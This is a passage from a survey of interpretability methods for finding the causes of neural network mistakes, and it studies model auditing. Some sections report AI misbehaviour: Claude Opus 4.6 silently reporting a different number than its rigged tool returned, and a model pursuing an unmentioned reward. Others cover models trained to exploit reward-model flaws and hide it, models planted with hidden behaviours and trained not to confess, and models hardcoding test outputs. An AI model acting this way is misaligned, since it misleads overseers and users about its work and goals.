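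Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues (2025), *Do I Know This Entity?*, provides some independent support. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown names. Changing these directions could make a model decline questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not. They had trained the autoencoders on a model without chat training, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training reused a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the model had already learned.

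Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from that quarter and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also warn that part of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. They hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer must match the graph. Changes in the model's answers are better evidence, and the table above lists only those.

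### Missing and misleading features

An investigator can inspect only the features that the transcoder has learned. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word. If a mistake depends on something in the error terms, the graph will not show its cause.

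The features that an autoencoder does learn can be misleading because of the sparsity penalty. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, so the number of "dog" features depends partly on the size its designers chose. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose there is a feature for words that begin with "s" and another for "snake". Activating both for the word "snake" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one, so training can build the "s" information into the "snake" feature and leave the general feature inactive for that word. The general feature's label would then be right for most words and wrong for a few that are hard to guess. This is a serious defect in a tool for finding errors, because an investigator may need exactly those exceptions.

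Researchers cannot normally count such failures because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data built from known features. In the ICML version, three of the four types of autoencoder tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A real model's activations may be easier or harder to separate into features, but the result shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right ones.

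In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of learned features for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations. They expected a few learned features to do better on new kinds of jailbreak, because a probe that can use every activation has more chances to pick up spurious correlations.

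The linear probe instead generalised better than the probes built on autoencoder features. Its chance of scoring a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one was above 0.999, even on the new jailbreaks and datasets. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fitted those examples and similar ones well, but did worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

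To test whether the autoencoder had discarded useful information, the researchers also fitted linear probes to its reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but about 0.04 to 0.05 lower for the new kinds. The lost information therefore mattered mainly on unusual inputs, where systematic mistakes often occur.

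Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing their own negative results and those of other groups. They qualified the result of their own experiment, noting that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no feature for it.

Detecting a known category from labelled examples is also different from explaining a mistake that nobody understands. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were promising for explaining such mistakes, and they had a small success. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and only the harmless collection contained questions. One of the features that best separated the two responded to question marks. A detector trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe, so the researchers corrected the data before fitting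 any probes.

Finding spurious correlations and poor data may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) detected both about as well with simple methods, such as reading the text that most activated a linear probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

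### Back to neurons

Researchers had often left out the neurons themselves as a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of learned features in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The difference between the two logits measures this preference.

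To test a circuit, they kept its neurons working normally and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the full model's margin in favour of the right verb, and m_none is the margin with every neuron set to its average. If these are 5 and 1, a circuit that gives a margin of 4.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. The margin should then fall to about 1. If it does not, neurons outside the circuit can do the same job.

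A circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This is a tiny share of Llama's neurons, even though Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each word at which it matters. Circuits of learned features needed to be about the same size to perform as well.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices of method. The first was which numbers to treat as the neurons. Each layer of neurons in Llama has 14,336 activations, which the model then mixes into 4,096 output numbers. Earlier studies used these outputs, but each output is a weighted sum of all the activations, so the effect of a single neuron spreads over thousands of numbers. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Features might also be expected to line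 up with the activations, because the network applies its non-linear step to each one separately.

The other change was to the attribution method. Earlier studies mostly used integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the current input. For example, part of a Llama neuron computes x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. If x is 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the result is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88, so slope times input gives the correct result. It treats attention patterns in a similar way and needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. The researchers used the simplified calculation only to choose neurons,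 and tested the circuits in the unaltered model.

These results show that a small number of neurons can account for a behaviour, but not that a person can understand those neurons. In the two-neuron example above, a circuit of both neurons would account perfectly for detecting prices, yet neither is a price neuron. Each of the 200 neurons might likewise take part in many other behaviours.

Arora and colleagues' second experiment still left much of the interpretation to the researchers. They traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in the chat version of Llama and obtained 257 neurons. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched the groups in Claude. They call the match striking because the model and the method were both different, but they knew the six groups before they chose the neurons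 and left out more than nine in ten. Some labels fit only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one that helps produce "Austin" responds to words ending in "un".

The interventions are more convincing. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model answer with the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron, whose description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals, was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions.

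Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, but say that they have since largely automated grouping and describing them. Inspecting neurons requires no second network, so an investigation can start at once and has no reconstruction error. For a particular mistake, it seems sensible to trace the neurons first and turn to learned features if the neurons are too hard to interpret. The published experiments do not settle which is better for diagnosing mistakes, because the model usually gets both the verb and the capital questions right.

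### Turning activations into text

Some developers now inspect their models' internals as part of testing before release. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes these tests, Anthropic lists attribution graphs, learned features and activation oracles among the tools it tried for investigating the model's behaviour.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in ordinary English. This makes inspection much easier, since there are no neurons or features to label, but the answers can be vague or invented. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the answers also come with no indication of confidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer,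 De Schamphelaere and colleagues made four changes to the training, which improved capability only slightly. They point out that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, without revealing anything about how the model used the text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, apply the idea of an autoencoder to text. One language model writes a description z of an activation list h, and another tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make

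|h − R(z)|²

small, where R(z) is the rebuilt list. So a few paragraphs of English take the place of the feature list f. Both models start with practice on ordinary summaries, because without it the descriptions sometimes degenerated into gibberish that still allowed good reconstruction. After training, the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description of activations from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it. There is no such check for claims about what the model was inferring, so they treat the descriptions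 as a source of hypotheses.

In one case this led to the apparent cause of a real mistake, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian example, they mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

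The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very weak clues, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This strongly supports the explanation, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about data the researchers had not yet examined. They do not report retraining the model without those examples, which would show whether the faulty data was the whole cause.

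In another case, Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. Deception also appeared in them, but only at the point where the model gave the number, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the final answer drew more on them than on the tool's result.

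Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of its activations just after the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often, and worked better than a random change. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a couplet worked only about half the time, so a description can capture something the model uses and still leave much of it out.

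## Tests in which the fault was known in advance

Researchers suspected that badly translated training examples made Claude Opus 4.6 switch languages, and when they looked for such examples, they found them. Few explanations of real mistakes are checked this directly, so researchers have planted faults in networks and asked people or other AI systems to find them. They found many obvious faults but missed many subtle ones. Pictures of inner neurons helped little, and the best results on language models came from prompting the model in varied ways.

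### Scoring a diagnosis

Transluce's account of the 9.11 error is persuasive, but nobody knows the true causes well enough to check it against them. Researchers also tend to publish their successful explanations, so a reader cannot tell how many faults the same method missed or wrongly reported.

Researchers who plant a fault in a network know what triggers it and how it affects the output. They can withhold this information from investigators and count how many of their answers are correct. If they also include networks without the fault, they can count false alarms. For example, if ten of twenty networks are faulty, an investigator might report a fault in eight of the faulty networks and six of the others. The investigator has then found 80% of the faults, but only 8 of the 14 reports (57%) are correct. With real errors, there would be no way to know which six of the 14 plausible reports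 were wrong.

### Hospital tags

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation of a network's answers would alert an engineer to a fault she doesn't know about. In their example, she receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays but relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images.

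Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for the faulty networks, one label always came with a signal, which was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers then added the signal to images that the network had given some other label. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the label that went with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal was added.

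The researchers tested four kinds of attribution map, which mark the pixels that contributed to an answer, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced it. They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept, such as stripes. None of these methods visualises neurons. TCAV uses the network's inner activations, but the user has to think of the concept first.

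When an X-ray contained the tag, the maps from a faulty network usually highlighted it, but maps from normal networks often did too. With one method, integrated gradients, the faulty network's maps of hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal network's maps scored 0.46, even though that network ignored the tag. The maps and TCAV both had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

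Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew about the possible spurious signals and the other did not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
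|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people without a warning more cautious about the faulty network, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 is hardly a rejection, and people who saw the influential training images also gave the normal network a 3. Only the group with both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network.

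By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations of this kind may be effective even when the user does not know what to look for. Neuron visualisations might also do better in principle, because an optimised image could show a hospital tag to someone who had never thought of tags and had no tagged X-rays. The study by Adebayo and colleagues does not show whether they would.

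### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did test a form of feature visualisation. A caricature is an optimised image that reproduces the pattern of activations a given photograph causes in one layer. The researchers made caricatures, and four kinds of attribution map, for 24 abnormal networks and 12 normal ones of the same design. A program then compared the pictures, with no person involved:

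anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's picture to the normal pictures) / (average distance between the normal pictures)

A score of 1 means that the suspect differs from the normal networks about as much as they differ from one another. The method "detected" a network if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every one of the 12 normal networks. This test is fairly lenient, because a thirteenth normal network would pass it by chance about once in 13 tries.

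Caricatures detected every network with a drastic abnormality, such as training on very noisy photographs. They also detected all six networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the label. But they detected only one of four networks trained on some images with the answer printed in the corner. They missed all three networks that had never seen a particular class, and one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

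Integrated gradients showed almost the opposite pattern on two of these faults. It detected the fault in all four networks with the printed answers but in only one of the six with backdoors. An investigator would therefore have to know what kind of fault to expect to choose the right method.

Detecting that a network is abnormal does not diagnose the fault. Denain and Steinhardt therefore tested whether the anomaly scores were higher for the photographs on which the network behaved abnormally. For the backdoored networks, caricatures from the last layer they tested ranked an affected photograph above an unaffected one 69% to 93% of the time. In earlier layers, the figure was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Attribution maps ranked the pair correctly 94% to 100% of the time, but neither kind of picture worked reliably for the printed answers.

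### Forks and cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of neuron pictures in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults in a single image classifier. Small stickers triggered four of the faults, so that a smiley face, for example, produced the label "bullfrog". The style of the whole image, such as a jellybean texture, triggered another four. Ordinary objects in the photograph triggered the last four, so that a fork, for example, produced the label "cicada". The stickers and styles produced the planted label 82% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects did so 31% to 43% of the time.

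The researchers compared nine feature-synthesis tools, which construct images that push a network towards a chosen label. Some were versions of feature visualisation. For each tool, 100 people saw ten images per fault and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together, bringing the total to 1,000 participants.

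The best single tool led people to the right answer 49% of the time. People who saw the output of all the tools did best, but not by a significant margin. No tool consistently revealed the style faults.

Feature visualisation had mixed results. Casper and colleagues visualised the faulty label's output and, separately, the ten neurons in the layer just before the logits that raised that output most when their activations were doubled. Pictures of these inner neurons were less helpful than pictures of the label's output. The researchers suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons at once, and that many of the ten pictures showed things unrelated to the fault.

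The method of making the pictures also mattered. The usual method, which adjusts waves across the image, did not convincingly succeed for inner neurons or label outputs. But when a small network generated the image instead, pictures of the label's output were among the best.

In some ways this task was harder than a real investigation. Participants could not look at photographs that activated the neurons or switch anything off. They also had no mislabelled photograph to start from. Someone investigating a real mistake usually has at least one, and a photograph of a fork that the network calls a cicada is a strong hint. The task was easier in another way, because participants chose from a list of eight answers that included the right one.

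Attribution maps would not have solved the problem. In a test of 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a sticker, most were little or no better at locating the sticker than a simple program that marks edges.

### The competition of 2024

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest on the same network. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so with an improved way of generating patches. Entrants could also try to name the triggers of four more faults, which the organisers had kept secret. These were the answers:

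| Entry | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

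Fifteen of the 20 answers were right, which is impressive given that nobody had a list to choose from. One wrong answer linked boxing gloves with punching bags. The two do go together, so the method had probably found an ordinary association instead of the planted one. Tagade and Rumbelow, who used a form of feature visualisation on the label outputs, also noticed that strong natural features of a label crowded the trigger out of the image.

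Both entries with perfect scores compared the faulty network with an ordinary one. Nicolson's method turns words into directions in the network's activations and lists those that affect a label more in the faulty network than in the ordinary one. Comparing networks is a clever way to find a planted fault, but it would be much less useful for finding a natural one. Ordinary networks also label bird feeders "hummingbird", so the comparison would hide that mistake.

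The tools in the competition still did not help people identify style faults. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the tools failed to capture styles or whether people find styles hard to recognise.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a similar exercise with a language model in 2025. One group trained the model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and also trained it not to disclose this. Other teams, who weren't told how it had been trained, then had to identify the model's objective. Between them, these teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and the training data.

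*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

The exercise shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but it gives little evidence of how much looking inside the network helps, because the successful teams might have got most of what they needed from the data. The one team that failed lacked that data, but it might also have been less skilled or less lucky, so its failure doesn't show that the data was decisive. The result does suggest that developers are much better placed than outsiders to explain ordinary mistakes, because outsiders rarely see the training data.

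### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat each search many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each way with two methods of stopping the model from admitting to the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

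The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most trials it had one other tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many different pieces of text, having the investigated model continue them, and passing all the results to the agent. Two other tools that generated varied prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three examines the model's internals.

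Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

Learned features had one clear success, with one of the models that were unduly sceptical about laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this fault in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 when it could see the active learned features. Some of these features were about regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

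In the same study, the agent failed to discover that some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a very good clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

A correct description of what is active inside a model may not be enough, because the investigator still has to work out what it implies. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use their tools better. The study's results are therefore more reliable for comparing what helped this agent than for setting a limit on what learned features can reveal.

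### Finding mistakes without reading neurons

A simple alternative is to look for what the errors have in common. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 method that extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images. Suppose a network misclassifies 200 photographs of dumbbells, and the word "rack" appears in 60 of their captions, or 30%. If it appears in only 5% of the captions for dumbbells that the network gets right, the word is six times as common among the errors.

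Grouping errors in this way takes little work and requires no access to the network's neurons. Unlike pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale, it also shows how common each kind of error is. But it can find only errors that occur in the available photographs, and the keyword may not be the cause. If the racks are all in dimly lit gyms, for example, the lighting could be causing the errors. To check, an investigator would have to photograph the same dumbbell on a rack and on the floor, in good light and bad.

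Casper and colleagues argue that someone who already has data containing the failures, such as suitable photographs, may learn as much by examining the network's answers as by using an interpretability tool.

Other methods construct new inputs that cause errors. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, started with an image generator and adjusted its inner activations until it produced a patch that made a classifier give a chosen wrong label. In simplified form, they minimised

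average of −log p(wrong label) + λR(patch)

Here p is the probability of the wrong label with the patch in the photograph, and R penalises fine noise. The average covers many photographs and patch positions, so the result does not depend on one lucky combination. Because the generator had learned to make realistic images, the patches tended to contain shapes that people could describe.

When the researchers searched for patches that would make the network label bees as flies, they got patches with coloured circles. They guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network had labelled the original "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the edited version "fly" with 97%. Activation atlases have led to the same kind of prediction, but the researchers made this one without looking at any neurons.

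The example does not show how often a traffic light would work. For each such pair of labels, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and published the six photographs, out of 50, with the largest increases. For comparison, they also tried a method based on feature visualisation, but it found nothing useful for making the network label Indian elephants as African ones, presumably because the two labels share most of their features. Searching for a patch that works specifically on photographs of Indian elephants avoids this problem.

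A person still had to notice the circles and think of a traffic light. SNAFUE, one of the tools in the 2023 comparison, automates this step. It searches a collection of natural images for ones that affect the network's activations much as the constructed patch does, then tests which of them fool the classifier.

Li and colleagues automate the whole investigation with an agent called SAIA. It guesses what a network relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and predicts which new images will score high and low. If the predictions fail, it revises the guess and repeats the process, usually finishing within two to four rounds. They tested it on 130 networks with 18 kinds of planted dependence, such as a bird detector that scores birds higher when they are on a beach.

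Ten additional networks each relied on two things. When a network needed both (for example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach), SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. An investigator of real mistakes could easily stop too soon as well.

SAIA also found that YOLOv8, a real object detector, relies partly on crossings to detect pedestrians, which would be worrying if it were used in a car. However, the tests with planted dependences cannot show whether SAIA is better than inspecting neurons. The researchers created these dependences by joining two existing networks with a rule that lowers the score when, for example, the beach is missing. No neuron had learned the dependence, so inspecting neurons could not have revealed it.

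### What inspection adds

Inspecting neurons is rarely the easiest way to discover that a mistake exists. It can cover more possible mistakes mainly because an investigator does not need to decide in advance which one to look for. To search for patches like the one for bees and flies, an investigator must choose an original label and a wrong one, and 1,000 labels make 999,000 such pairs. Neuhaus and colleagues checked every ImageNet label in about 13 hours, although they would have missed any trigger that their combinations of neurons did not separate.

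Inspection can also explain more than the other methods. Grouping errors or constructing a patch may show that noodles cause the label "wok", but not whether the same detector contributes to other mistakes. If inspection shows that it does, an investigator can predict those mistakes too, and a repair such as SpuFix can target the detector directly. Inspection is worth the extra effort mainly when simpler tests have confirmed the mistake but left several possible causes.

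### Are planted faults realistic?

All these tests are open to the objection that planted faults may be unlike those that networks learn by themselves. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting a fault usually creates a strong link between trigger and label, which could make the fault much easier to find than a real one.

There is good evidence for this concern in language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject. It compared each model's activations before and after this training, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The differences often revealed the subject. For instance, in a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they pointed to the word "culinary".

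An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A tool might therefore do well on planted behaviours by picking up traces that broader training would not leave. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own models.

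Planted faults are harder to identify in one respect, though. Forks have no natural connection to cicadas, so common sense doesn't help, whereas anyone might guess that a network associates noodles with woks. The fork is therefore a fairer test of whether the pictures themselves reveal the fault.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that finding planted faults is a basic sanity check. If a tool cannot reveal a strong, simple fault, there is little reason to trust it with a weak, complicated one. That seems right, but it makes failures more informative than successes. Even failures call for some caution, because a different questionnaire or a more skilled investigator might have produced a different result.

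Researchers can also make planted faults more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. The objection also applies less to the study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose networks learned the hospital tag from their training images much as a real network might.

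An even better test would apply the same tools to natural mistakes whose causes researchers have since established, such as CoinRun agents running past the coin.

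## Tracing how a mistaken behaviour was learned

Researchers traced the CoinRun agent's fault to its training by changing the levels, not by examining the finished network. A finished network shows what training produced but not always how, because different training histories can lead to the same neuron. To tell these histories apart, researchers track how a mechanism develops during training, estimate which training examples mattered most, or retrain the network on changed data.

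### Noodles in woks

Carter and colleagues suspected that noodles became evidence for "wok" because noodles appeared in more training photographs of woks than of frying pans, but they did not report a count.

A count would be easy to make, and it would predict more than a yes or no. Suppose that noodles appear in 20% of the wok photographs and 4% of the frying-pan ones, that there are equally many of each, and that noodles are unrelated to the other clues. Adding noodles to a photograph should then raise the "wok" logit, relative to the "frying pan" logit, by

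ln(0.20 / 0.04) − ln(0.80 / 0.96) ≈ 1.8

The second term is there because a pan without noodles is slight evidence against a wok. If pasted noodles shifted the logits by 5 instead, the count could not be the whole explanation. If noodles were equally common in both sets, the suspicion would probably be wrong.

Even if the count were lopsided, the network could have learned the mistake in more than one way. Cooks may use woks for noodles more often. But ImageNet also has the label "carbonara", and whoever sorted the photographs may have put pans of noodles under that label. The network would end up with the same noodle neuron in both cases, but the remedy would be more photographs in the first case and different labels in the second. The network may also have learned to detect noodles for "carbonara" and connected the detector to "wok" for some unrelated reason.

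Retraining would test whether the proportions matter. One could train networks on the original photographs, on a set with enough noodle-filled woks removed to make noodles equally common in photographs of woks and frying pans, and on a set with the same number of noodle-free woks removed. If Carter's suspicion is right, pasted noodles should lose most of their effect only in networks trained on the second set, and reversing the original proportions should make noodles push a network towards answering "frying pan".

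Each version would need several networks with different random starting weights, because the same data can produce different results. The igloo patch, for example, fooled only one scene classifier. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a clearer case, in which networks learn one of two algorithms for the same arithmetic task.

### A mechanism that forms before the behaviour changes

Researchers can also examine checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved during training. In the best worked example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

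The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs (epochs), its accuracy on the untrained pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network does the sum. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, like hours on a clock. Its logit for each possible answer c is roughly

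logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and each αₖ is a constant. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. One wave is not enough, since the wave for k = 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8. But the wave for k = 35 gives that answer about −0.99, so the right answer gets the highest total.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any of the five waves from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing other waves did no harm. The neurons were also unusually easy to interpret, as 433 of the 512 mostly followed a single wave. The researchers could plot a neuron's activation for every possible pair of numbers, so they could not miss a rare input that activated it, as someone looking at photographs might.

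They then went back over the training run and measured two losses, which are low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The restricted loss keeps only the five waves in the logits, so it falls as the final mechanism improves. The excluded loss removes those waves and tests the network on its training pairs, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
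|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first the network memorises its training data. Over the next 8,000 epochs its answers hardly improve, but it gradually builds the mechanism that later produces correct ones. An ordinary test at epoch 9,000 would not have revealed this mechanism. A mechanism that causes mistakes could presumably form unnoticed in the same way.

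The measures show when the network changed, but they do not fully explain why. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights fell as the mechanism formed. Altering the training gave more direct evidence. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it did not happen without weight decay or some similar restraint.

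This approach is poorly suited to giving early warning of a fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not have calculated the restricted loss without knowing the five waves, and they had no way to predict when the test loss would drop. They also needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network with one task.

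*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a more automatic method to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It uses crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn from several checkpoints at once, so researchers can follow a single feature from one checkpoint to the next. They compared checkpoints after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features often responded to particular tokens, and later ones to whole grammatical categories. Some of this change happened after the model's accuracy levelled off.

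Even if a model makes the same mistake at the same rate throughout training, the mechanism behind it may have changed. Comparisons over long stretches of training are also harder, because more of the crosscoder's features go unused and it reconstructs the activations less well. If a feature appears between two checkpoints, the training text between them did not necessarily cause it, since the feature may build on much earlier training.

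### Giving one example more weight

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z when the network has weights θ. Giving z a small extra weight ε means training the network to minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where n is the number of training examples. For a small ε, the best weights move by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. The influence of z on another example z′ is then

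I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that removing z should raise the loss on z′, so z supports the output. To investigate a mistake, one can let z′ be the input paired with the wrong answer. The training examples with the highest scores are then the main candidates for its cause.

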